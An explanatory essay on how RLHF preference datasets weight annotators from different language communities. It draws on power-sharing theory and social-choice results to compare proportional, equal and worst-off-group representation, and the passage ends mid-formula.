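# Representing many linguistic communities in human preference data for AI alignment

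## How preference data are collected and where the choice between communities arises

Human preference data record which of several responses from a language model a person judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data for alignment, which means steering a model's behaviour toward goals the developers have set. The people who judge the responses are called annotators, and together they form a dataset's annotator pool. Some are paid and some are volunteers. The pool is tiny compared with the public it is meant to represent. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what five companies have published about their methods, reports that OpenAI used 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

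A language community, meaning people who share a first language and usually some ethnic or cultural identity, may want different things from a model than its neighbours. How far preferences follow language is an empirical question, but anyone who builds an annotator pool decides, deliberately or not, how many annotators come from each community, how much their judgments count, and what happens when communities disagree. Countries with several language groups have long faced similar choices about parliaments and cabinets. Some allocate seats by population, some give each group the same number, some let a group veto decisions, and some reserve no fixed share for any group.

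### From a judgment to a model

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a large amount of web text, then trains it further on examples of instructions and good answers. The next step, as Chalkidis describes it, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare responses, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. Developers need the reward model because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, and because a model in training produces more answers than people could score.

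InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split every ranking into pairs, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Anthropic's early annotators chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Both methods produce records of the form "this person preferred X to Y".

The usual way to turn that pile into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. Each response gets a score *r*, and the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one to the other:

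$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \frac{e^{r(X)}}{e^{r(X)} + e^{r(Y)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(X) - r(Y))}}$$

Say four people compare X and Y, and three choose X. Training starts from arbitrary scores and penalizes the reward model for each judgment. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With equal scores, that probability is 50% and the average penalty is 0.69. If the model scores X 1.1 higher than Y, it predicts X with probability 75%, which matches the share of people who chose X, and the average penalty falls to 0.56, the lowest possible. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 1.1 and 0 give the same result as 5.1 and 4.

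A real reward model is a neural network that computes the score from the prompt and the response, so it can also score responses that no annotator has seen. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A second penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on English-language judgments and used it to tune Meta's Llama 3.3. This raised the model's score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult requests, from 62.4 to 87.0.

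The score in the formula depends on the prompt and the response, with no term for the person who judged. A three-to-one split within one community therefore produces the same gap in scores as a disagreement between two unanimous communities, one three times the size of the other. In both cases, the dissenting quarter only makes the gap somewhat smaller than if everyone had agreed.

### Four communities and one disputed answer

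In a hypothetical country with four language communities, a user asks a chatbot whether to turn down a job abroad in order to look after ageing parents. Response X starts from duty to the family, and response Y starts from the user's own wishes.

| Community | Share of population | Members who prefer X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 25% | 52% |
| C | 12% | 80% |
| D | 3% | 90% |

People often confuse three separate choices here. One is *allocation*, which is how many annotators the developer recruits from each community. In a pool of 100, allocation by population means 60 people from A, 25 from B, 12 from C and 3 from D, while equal allocation means 25 from each.

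*Weighting* is how much each community's judgments count in training, regardless of how many people were recruited from it. A developer can recruit 25 people from each community, then restore the population shares exactly by counting every judgment from A 2.4 times and every judgment from D 0.12 times. This helps because 25 people give a much better picture of D than three do. It is riskier to recruit three people from D and weight them up to a quarter of the total, because one of them changing their mind would then move the overall result by more than eight percentage points. Survey researchers know both methods well. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommend setting quotas for each stratum of the target population at recruitment and reweighting statistically afterwards.

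The *decision rule* turns the many judgments into one behaviour. The most common rule is an average. Weighted by population, support for X is

$$0.60 \times 40 + 0.25 \times 52 + 0.12 \times 80 + 0.03 \times 90 = 49.3\%$$

and X loses. With equal weights it is (40 + 52 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 65.5%, and X wins. Nobody in the country has changed their mind.

Requiring mutual consent gives a third outcome. If the majority in each community must agree before the model adopts a response, A blocks X, the other three block Y, and the default stands. The default is whatever the model would do without an agreement, perhaps giving a cautious list of things to consider, and somebody has to choose that too. Another rule is to pick the response that is better for the least satisfied community. That community is A under X, where 40% get the response they prefer, and D under Y, where only 10% do. The rule therefore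 picks X, whatever D's size.

The population-weighted result is so close that a proportional pool of 100 people would favour X about four times in ten, purely because of who happened to be in it. Saying that a response "wins" also simplifies what training does. Under the standard form of RLHF, the best attainable model gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the response's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If β is 0.1, a common setting, and the model begins by giving X and Y equally often, the population-weighted judgments leave X at about 43% of answers. The equally weighted judgments favour X by roughly two to one, and they push it to 99.8%.

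### Alternatives to a single averaged answer

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values differ, instead of fitting the systems to one averaged set of values. In a 2024 paper, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues divided its aims into three forms, and researchers have largely kept their scheme.

In the *Overton* form, named after the range of opinions acceptable in public debate, one response covers all the reasonable views. The chatbot would tell the user about both family duty and personal ambition. A *steerable* model answers from a given view when asked, so a user from D could get an answer that reflects D's views. A *distributional* model matches the spread of views in a population. Over many conversations, it would give X 49.3% of the time and Y the rest.

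Each of these still requires a choice between communities. A distributional model needs a population to match, and the target becomes 65.5% if its makers count the four communities equally. A steerable model can reflect the preferences of people in D only if it has learned them, which depends partly on how many of those people the developer recruited. The Overton form requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and that person can easily leave out a view that rarely appears in the data.

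Xu and colleagues suggest measures of success that fit these aims. One, pluralism fidelity, is the distance between the spread of the model's answers and the spread of human answers. Another, minority regret, is how much a minority loses compared with having a model trained for it alone. If regret is measured by the share of people who get the response they prefer, D loses 80 percentage points when the model settles on Y, because 10% are satisfied instead of 90%. A loses 20 points when the model settles on X.

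All this requires data that preserve disagreement between annotators, and preference datasets often don't. Xu and colleagues complain that the major public ones either had one annotator per item or merged several annotators' judgments into one label. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

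### The vocabulary of power-sharing

The political half of the comparison comes mostly from Arend Lijphart, a Dutch-American political scientist who asked how countries such as the Netherlands and Belgium stayed democratic despite deep social divisions. His answer, consociationalism, has four elements. The leaders of all the main groups govern jointly. Groups receive seats, public jobs and public money in proportion to their size. Each group can veto decisions on matters vital to it. Each group also largely runs its own affairs, typically schooling and culture. The original theory therefore combined proportionality and the veto, which look like competing options for an annotator pool.

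Later scholars, above all John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary, split the model into two types. *Corporate* power-sharing assigns quotas and vetoes to groups named in the constitution, as in Bosnia and Herzegovina, whose presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member. *Liberal* power-sharing uses inclusive rules open to whatever groups form. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 entitled any party with at least 20 of the 400 National Assembly seats to a share of cabinet posts, without mentioning race or language. The distinction applies fairly directly to annotators. A developer can list communities and fill a quota for each, or set a threshold that any large enough group of like-minded annotators could meet, whatever language they speak.

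### Who is in today's pools

Outsiders mostly cannot tell whose preferences were used to train the leading commercial models. Chalkidis found detailed information about annotators only in the early papers. InstructGPT's contractors worked in English, and the annotators for Anthropic's first public dataset all lived in the United States, 68% of them white. Anthropic later mentioned adding some non-English feedback for Claude 2, without saying how much. The documents for newer models contain little about annotators. Developers also increasingly rely on judgments that a model generates from written principles, so whose preferences count depends partly on who writes the principles. Even when people do the labelling, they may not decide which values the labels should reflect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out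 that project managers and clients often make that choice.

Open datasets are easier to examine. The oldest multilingual one is OpenAssistant, described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), for which more than 13,000 volunteers wrote and ranked messages in 35 languages. Each language's share depended on who volunteered. English dominates because the project grew out of the English-speaking open-source community, and Spanish comes second because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning publicised the project. English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian together make up over 83% of the messages, and the other 30 languages make up the rest. A few contributors supplied much of the material. In a survey of 270 participants, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. The survey was distributed on the project's chat server, so it probably overrepresents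 the most active members, but their judgments also have the most influence on the dataset.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose participants more deliberately for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and had them talk with 21 models and rate the replies. In Britain and the United States they took samples of 300, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies with quotas that gave each world region a similar presence. The sample is thus designed to be proportional within two countries and close to equal between regions. The team chose this design for practical reasons, not because of a theory of representation. Prolific offered census matching only for those two countries, and its workers elsewhere were so concentrated in Europe and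 North America that they would otherwise have dominated the sample. All the participants spoke English, and the team acknowledges that the sample still leans white, Western and educated.

Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset used over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions and covers 13 natural languages besides English. About a fifth of its 40,476 comparisons are in those languages. Of that fifth, 30.2% are in Chinese, 10.4% in Korean, and 10.1% each in French and Spanish, with Indonesian the lowest at 2.1%. The shares follow how often each language appeared in a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023, so they reflect early use of a chatbot rather than population or an equal split. A dataset can draw annotators from many countries and still leave out languages spoken there. Hindi, Arabic and Bengali are missing, although India supplied 19.9%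 of the annotators for the programming questions and Egypt 15.4%. The instructions for that part told annotators to skip any task that required fluency in a language other than English.

The two multilingual datasets also show that a decision rule can be applied well before anyone trains a reward model. Kilcher and colleagues merged conflicting rankings with ranked pairs, a voting method devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, which locks in the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would create a cycle. If two volunteers rank three replies P, Q, R and a third ranks them Q, P, R, the dataset records P, Q, R. Wang and colleagues had three to five people score each pair from −3 to 3, kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. If five annotators give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the final score is −2, and the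 two people who liked the other response have no effect on it. This is sensible quality control for a question about a bug in a program, but for the question about the ageing parents it could remove communities C and D from many comparisons without anyone having decided to exclude them.

Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, comes closest to treating its annotator pool as a representative body. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) gathered 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement on a single prompt and try different decision rules on the same judgments. The team also released subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity for all five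 countries.

Alongside the dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries and found wide differences within every country in the responses people prefer. They call the survey nationally representative and the dataset the most representative of its kind to date, but they don't call the dataset's balanced subsets representative, having matched them on fewer traits than the survey. They matched the survey to each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States, but not on language. Participants in India saw the questions in Hindi or English, though only about 44% of Indians gave Hindi as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. A regional quota brings people from Tamil Nadu into the sample, but only those who can comfortably read Hindi or English, and they are likely to be more urban and better off than their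 neighbours. Speakers of Tamil, Bengali or Telugu may well have taken part, but they were sampled as Indians rather than as speakers of those languages, and no one can check whether they resemble the speakers who could not take part.

The same gap occurs in smaller countries with better statistics. Roughly 0.8% of people in Britain speak Welsh. A British sample of 300, matched on age, gender and ethnicity as PRISM's was, should contain two or three Welsh speakers on average, but it could meet all its quotas with none. Adding first language to the quotas would correct the number of Welsh speakers in the sample. To collect judgments of responses written in Welsh, the developer would also need prompts and model answers in the language, and annotators fluent enough to compare them.

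## The case for representation in proportion to population

The main argument for a proportional pool is that it counts every person once. In the hypothetical country with communities A, B, C and D, weighting the communities equally gives one person in D as much influence as 20 people in A, and whoever sets those weights has to justify them. A proportional pool requires no judgment about which communities matter more. It also makes disputes about where one language ends and another begins less important. Colloquial Hindi and Urdu are almost completely mutually intelligible, and linguists can count them as one language or two. Their speakers get the same number of places in a proportional pool either way, but equal shares per language would double their places if they counted as two.

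A proportional sample is also statistically convenient, because its plain average estimates the population's average without correction. Reweighting a sample with equal numbers from each community estimates the same average, but less precisely. A reweighted sample of 25 people from each community estimates the country's overall preference between responses X and Y as precisely as about 55 people recruited in proportion to population.

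*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) gives the argument a formal basis by treating alignment as a form of representative democracy. A developer sees random people's opinions on random questions and must settle every question for everyone. When each question has two possible answers, majority vote on the sample comes close, with high probability, to the choices that agree with the most people on average. The number of judgments required does not depend on the size of the population. It grows with the flexibility of the model and roughly quadruples each time the developer halves the error. But the theorem assumes that the sample comes from a known population, which someone has to choose.

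### In proportion to what?

The table below gives 2026 estimates of speaker numbers from Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of the world's languages, as reproduced in *List of languages by total number of speakers*. The last column, from Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, is a rough guide to early ChatGPT users.

| Language | First-language speakers (millions) | All speakers (millions) | Share of HelpSteer3's non-English comparisons |
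|---|---|---|---|
| English | 372 | 1,493 | not applicable |
| Mandarin | 988 | 1,183 | 30.2% (all Chinese) |
| Hindi | 347 | 611 | none |
| Spanish | 487 | 561 | 10.1% |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 0 | 335 | none |
| French | 75 | 334 | 10.1% |
| Bengali | 234 | 274 | none |

If annotators were allocated by number of first-language speakers, Mandarin would get 2.7 for every English one. If all speakers were counted, English would get more than Mandarin. Spanish would get 6.5 annotators for every French one under the first count, 1.7 under the second, and only one under the third. Modern Standard Arabic has no first-language speakers, because people grow up speaking regional varieties, which Ethnologue lists separately.

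Counting all speakers of each language conflicts with the principle that each person counts once, since someone from Kolkata who speaks Bengali, Hindi and English appears in three rows of the table. This count is more useful for working out who could judge a response written in a given language.

If a company recruits annotators in proportion to usage, people who find its chatbot poor in their language will use it less and then have fewer annotators to improve it. Users are easy to count and are affected by the answers, but they can differ from the people with most at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a company that asks its customers what they want from a college admissions chatbot. Most customers come from high-income families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.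 The company trains the chatbot to mention it less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

The number of people affected depends on what a model is for. Suppose an Indian ministry used an English-language chatbot to handle benefit claims. About 19% of Indians speak English, roughly 0.02% as a first language, but the decisions would affect claimants of every language. A pool of the chatbot's users could include only people who speak English, while a pool matched to the country's first languages in the 2011 census would have about 44 Hindi speakers, eight Bengali speakers and six Tamil speakers in every 100 people.

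If each person is to count once, it seems that each community's share should be based on its number of first-language speakers among the people affected. However, it is hard to list everyone a global chatbot affects, and communities often dispute the census. A developer that adopts proportionality still has to make a political choice, because which population it counts can change a community's share several times over.

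### Why a proportional pool can give one-sided answers

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) start with an example in which slightly more than half the population prefers one response and everyone else prefers another. If a developer trains a reward model on perfectly proportional data and then optimizes the language model against it without constraint, the language model always gives the larger group's response. If the second group were slightly larger instead, the model would always give the second response.

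Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has the same result. It uses no scores and looks for a model whose responses no rival model can beat in a head-to-head vote. If one response beats all the others, the model always gives that response. The model mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, with P preferred to Q, Q to R and R to P.

With more groups, the outcome can be even more lopsided. Suppose there are ten groups, each with a different favourite response and evenly divided over the other nine responses. One group has 10.1% of the population, another has 9.9%, and the rest have 10% each. Both methods always give the largest group's favourite, so the other 89.9% of people never see theirs.

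Actual training is less abrupt, thanks to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that model gives both responses equally often and a share *w* of people prefer the first, the best attainable model gives the first response with probability

$$\frac{w^{1/\beta}}{w^{1/\beta} + (1-w)^{1/\beta}}$$

where β is again the penalty's strength. With β at 0.1, a 55% majority gets its response 88% of the time, and a 60% majority gets it 98% of the time. Setting β to 1 would reproduce the population's split exactly, but a penalty that strong would also hold back the improvements that the training is for.

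### Reward training as a Borda count

With more than two responses, standard reward training ranks them in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. If there are three responses, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. A response's average score is the average number of rivals that voters rank below it.

The match follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. Training reaches its lowest penalty when, for every response *i*,

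$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The left side is *i*'s Borda score, the sum of how often people preferred *i* to each of its rivals. The right side adds up the reward model's predictions, and it rises with *i*'s reward. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the result for data with hidden context, which is information that influences judgments but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who made them.

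The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often and that each response can have any score. Real reward models score all responses with one set of parameters, so they only approximate the Borda order. In some theoretical cases, they reverse a preference that everybody shares.

An example from Kim and colleagues fits the question about ageing parents if the model can also suggest a compromise:

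| Share of population | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Duty | Compromise | Own wishes |
| 30% | Compromise | Duty | Own wishes |
| 25% | Own wishes | Compromise | Duty |

The compromise wins with a score of 1.3, against 1.2 for duty and 0.5 for the user's own wishes, although only 30% like it best. The 25% who favour the user's own wishes don't get their first choice, but without them duty would have won. Minorities can therefore influence the outcome under the Borda count if there is a middle option. Halpern and colleagues note the standard complaint that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

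The outcome also depends on which responses the annotators see. Suppose the model writes a clumsier version of the duty answer, and everybody ranks it just below the original. The duty answer now scores 2.2 and the compromise 1.85, so the duty answer wins even though nobody has changed how they rank the three original answers. Models often generate many versions of one answer, which can skew the result even when the annotator pool is proportional.

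Minorities lose even this influence when developers reduce each comparison to its majority vote before training, which Halpern and colleagues say is common. A 51–49 split then looks the same as a unanimous judgment. Training on these labels follows another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

### Getting proportional answers from pairwise data

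Kim and colleagues set out what a proportional model would have to do. Let $w_k$ be the share of people whose favourite is response $y_k$, and let $\pi(y_k)$ be how often the model gives it. *Population-proportional alignment* requires, for every response with any first-choice support,

$$\frac{\pi(y_k)}{w_k} \geq \alpha$$

where α is above 0 and at most 1, and can vary with the population's preferences. If 12% of people favour a response and the model gives it 6% of the time, the ratio is 0.5. The worst ratio across all responses measures how proportional the model is.

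*Population-bounded manipulability* limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. However its members rank the responses, their favourite's probability $\pi'(y_k)$ must satisfy

$$\pi'(y_k) \leq \gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2, \qquad \gamma_1 > 0,\quad \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$$

A group can then force its favourite into every answer only if it is the whole population. Standard reward training and NLHF fail both tests, no matter how loosely the constants are set.

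A very simple rule, which theorists call *random dictatorship*, passes both tests perfectly. It picks one person at random for each answer and gives that person's favourite response. Each response's chance of appearing therefore equals the share of people who favour it, and no group can gain by lying about its preferences.

However, pairwise comparisons do not show how many people rank each response first. In one population, a third of people rank three responses P, Q, R, a third rank them Q, P, R, and a third rank them R, P, Q. In another, two thirds rank them P, Q, R and one third rank them R, Q, P. In both populations, two thirds prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer P to R, and two thirds prefer Q to R. Random dictatorship would give each response a third of the time in the first population. In the second, it would give P two thirds of the time and never give Q. An algorithm given only the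 pooled comparisons cannot distinguish the two populations.

Kim and colleagues therefore work from an upper limit. Everyone whose favourite is $y_i$ prefers it to each of its rivals, so their share cannot exceed $y_i$'s support in its worst head-to-head contest. They call this limit $u_i$ and give each response in proportion to it:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}, \qquad u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \text{ preferred to } y_j)$$

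For the ageing-parents question, the limits are 0.55 for the compromise, 0.45 for duty and 0.25 for own wishes. Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, means the model would give the compromise 44% of the time, duty 36% and own wishes 20%. The true shares are 30%, 45% and 25%, so no favourite gets less than 80% of its true share. When there are only two responses, the method matches the true shares exactly.

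With *M* responses, no algorithm using pairwise data can guarantee a ratio above 2/*M* for all populations, so the highest possible guarantee for ten responses is 0.2. The proven bound on what a group can gain by misreporting is also loose. It would allow a group with 20% of the population to push its favourite to 60% of answers.

The method gives up some popularity to represent people more proportionally. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard reward training chose films that people preferred to a random pick 77.8% of the time, but at least one film with first-choice support never appeared. People preferred the new method's choices in 59.9% of such comparisons, and every film with first-choice support received at least 49% of its proportional share. Adjusting one setting moves the method gradually towards the majority's choice, and at the extreme of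 that setting it matched standard training on both measures.

The tests on a small language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, were less conclusive. For questions about favourite colours, the worst-served of ten colours got about 9% of its share, compared with essentially nothing under direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Another test used GPT-4.1 to generate responses for two imaginary groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. When the groups disagreed about whether responses should be friendly or unfriendly, the lowest ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.50. When they disagreed about the level of expertise, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. Both tests used simulated evaluators, so they provide little evidence about how the method would work with real communities.

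Some of this difficulty comes from discarding information. Kim and colleagues designed their method for data in which group membership is unknown, but a developer who recruits by first language knows which community made each judgment. The developer can also ask people to name their favourite in addition to comparing pairs.

### Permanent minorities

Majority rule is easier to accept when the losers have a chance of winning later. If A's members agree with one another and differ from everyone else on family, religion and manners, their 60% majority decides all those questions. A proportional pool would record the other communities' views accurately, but the model would still never follow them. This is the main objection to proportional representation, and Qiu's theorem does not address it because it concerns average agreement across the population, which can be high even when the same people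 lose every time.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that fitting one reward model to pooled preferences systematically under-aligns minority groups. The experiments used controlled data and fixed clusters of preferences, so they isolate the cause but don't show how large the effect is in commercial systems. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, also found that averaging served some groups poorly when several groups trained a shared model. Giving more weight to groups that had been poorly served so far improved the worst-served group's alignment by up to 28%. But this gives up equal weight for each person, which is the purpose of proportionality. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda-like averaging can erase rare preferences and also dilute a large group's strong preference.

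Counting how many people prefer each response also ignores how strongly they prefer it, as the Pell Grant example shows. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first. One comparison per annotator isn't enough to distinguish the two responses, but two per annotator are enough under fairly mild assumptions.

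Defenders of proportional pools can reply that the decision rule is at fault, and that developers can make the answers proportional without changing whom they recruit. The model could vary its answers, offer several at once, or adapt to the user. These options have quite different effects. The next table shows how many people in each of the four communities would get the response they prefer, X or Y.

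| Community | Always Y | X 49.3% of the time, at random | The majority response in the user's community |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 48% | 50% | 52% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| D | 10% | 49% | 90% |
| Whole population | 51% | 50% | 61% |

Varying the response at random helps D a great deal but hurts A, and it gives everyone only a roughly even chance of getting the response that suits them. It also ignores who is asking, so a user from A may get the response that suits D. Adapting the response to the user does better for the population as a whole and makes no community worse off than under Y. But this requires knowing the user's community and what its members prefer, and a proportional pool of 100 people includes only three from D, too few to estimate D's preferences reliably.

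When a model offers several answers in order, that one ranking has to represent many people's rankings, a problem voting theorists have recently studied. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, observes that if 51% of voters hold one ranking and 49% hold its reverse, most classical rules return the first. Lederer instead requires the final ranking to agree with each voter ranking on a share of pairs at least equal to the share of voters who hold it, with the number of pairs rounded down. One rule that achieves this places the Borda winner first, reduces the weight of the rankings that helped it win, and repeats this for the next place. Because of the rounding, small groups may still get nothing. If everyone in D held the same ranking, their 3% would guarantee agreement on one pair only if the list had at least nine responses.

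An older guarantee, *proportionality for solid coalitions*, gives a group places according to its size if all its members rank the same set of responses above everything else. Communities rarely agree that closely, and a group can lose its whole guarantee if one member ranks an outside response above part of that set. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, show that there is always a ranking in which the group loses at most one place for each different outside response that disrupts its agreement, however many members like that response. For example, a quarter of the population entitled to two of the first eight places would keep at least one after a single such disruption. A community whose members disagree in many different ways can still lose all its guaranteed places. Applied in reverse, the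 same guarantee gives each group a veto in proportion to its size, which keeps responses it dislikes away from the top.

A developer could also train several reward models and use them together. In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that a small set of rankings standing in for a larger one can always give solid coalitions their proportional share, but cannot always preserve how people split on every pair of responses. If each of the four communities were unanimous, ten reward models would guarantee six places to A, two to B, one to C and none to D. Guaranteeing D a place would take 34 models.

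Some decisions require a single answer, which can't be divided among communities. A company may want one policy on which requests its chatbot refuses, or one default answer for users it knows nothing about. Varying refusals at random would defeat their purpose, and adapting them to each community would mean giving up the common policy. If 60% of people agree with one another on these questions, their preference still wins every time.

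## The case for equal representation of each community

A developer might recruit the same number of people from every community for either of two reasons. The first is that a handful of annotators can give only a rough idea of what people in D want, which isn't enough for a model to serve them well. The second is that if communities are partners of equal standing, like the states in the United Nations General Assembly, each should have the same say. A developer persuaded only by the first reason can recruit equally and then weight each community's judgments by its share of the population, so that every person still counts equally. A developer persuaded by the second must also give each community equal weight, which conflicts directly with proportional representation.

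### Equal numbers as a way to measure every community

Suppose the developer can afford 2,000 annotators and asks each of them to choose between X and Y. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of *n* people is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share who prefer X. The margins below, in percentage points, assume an even split, which makes them as wide as they can be.

| Community | Proportional places | Margin | Equal places | Margin |
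|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 2.8 | 500 | 4.4 |
| B | 500 | 4.4 | 500 | 4.4 |
| C | 240 | 6.3 | 500 | 4.4 |
| D | 60 | 12.7 | 500 | 4.4 |
| Whole country, weighted by population | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2,000 | 2.9 |

The formula does not include the size of the community. A sample of 60 people describes a community of 60,000 about as well as it describes one of 60 million, so D's small population is no reason to give it a small sample. For the question about ageing parents, 60 people would be plenty, because 90% of D prefers X. But if D were split 55 to 45 on another question, a sample of 60 would point to the wrong majority about 20% of the time, and a sample of 500 about 1% of the time.

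The cost is the wider margin for the whole country, since A now has 500 annotators instead of 1,200.

International surveys make this trade-off. Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, interviews about 1,000 people in most member states and about 500 in the smallest, including Malta, with fewer than 600,000 inhabitants. It publishes results for each country and weights them by population to calculate EU-wide figures. The European Social Survey, an academic project, asks for an effective sample of 1,500 people per country, or 800 where the population is under two million. It also asks national teams to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 5% of residents speak as their first language, a threshold that D's language would not meet.

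Better measurement helps D only if the developer uses the community-level results. If all 2,000 judgments go into one reward model with population weights, D's 500 people count for 3%, and knowing their views more precisely barely changes the reward model. The extra precision matters if the model adapts its answers to the user's community, if the developer checks how each community fares, or if the decision rule gives communities weight in their own right.

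### Equal weight as a matter of standing

Supporters of equal weight can argue that counting each person once is little comfort to the members of D if they are a permanent minority and lose every disputed question. They can also argue that population shares are a poor moral baseline. Many languages are small today partly because governments kept them out of schools and offices, and weighting by population carries the effects of those policies into the model.

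One objection is that communities have no interests beyond those of their members. On that view, nothing justifies the 20-to-one gap in influence between a person in D and a person in A. Equal weight also does nothing for minorities inside a community, such as the 10% of D who prefer Y. The disagreement is over whether a language community has a claim of its own, for instance to survive as a community, that remains after all individual claims are counted. People who think it doesn't may still want to help D if its members get much worse answers than everyone else. Their reason would apply to whoever is worst off, whatever the size of their community, and researchers have turned it into a training objective.

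### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replaced the average with the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which maximizes the lowest level of satisfaction in society. Each group *u* has its own reward model $r_u$, and training looks for the language model π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

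The first term is the average reward that the least satisfied group gives the model's responses *y* to prompts *x*. The second is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the algorithm first infers the groups. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

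The worst-off rule differs from equal weighting, although both ignore population. In the example with four communities, an equally weighted average favours X by 65.5% to 34.5%. If the developer measures satisfaction by the share of people who get the response they prefer, and lets the model vary its answer, the worst-off rule gives X exactly half the time. This satisfies 50% of every community, while any other mix leaves either A or D below 50%. The same happens whenever at least one community mostly prefers X and at least one mostly prefers the other response, so even a tiny community can limit a national majority to getting its preferred response half the time.

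*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) includes a short proof of why averages neglect small groups. Suppose a change to the model benefits everyone outside the worst-off group by Δ and harms that group by the same amount. If the group's share is ε, the average rises by (1 − 2ε)Δ, so training for the average accepts the change whenever the group is less than half of the total. For D, the average rises by 0.94Δ. The worst-off rule rejects the change, but the main philosophical objection to this rule is that it would also reject a change that harmed D a thousandth as much.

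Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments were small and used artificial groups. In one, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training of GPT-2 produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. In another experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and a single reward model predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the two groups were equally large. Its accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing, when the majority was ten times the size of the minority.

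GPT-4 compared responses from the final models in that experiment with those from the starting model. On one pair of groups, the model trained for the worst-off group won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. A model given ordinary training on ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%. Ordinary training on evenly balanced data raised the minority figure to 52.0%, so balancing the data accounted for nearly half of the minority's gain. With only 50 test prompts, differences of a few points could be chance.

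Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted the idea to direct preference optimization. If $L_g(\pi)$ is the average training penalty on group *g*'s judgments, the objective is

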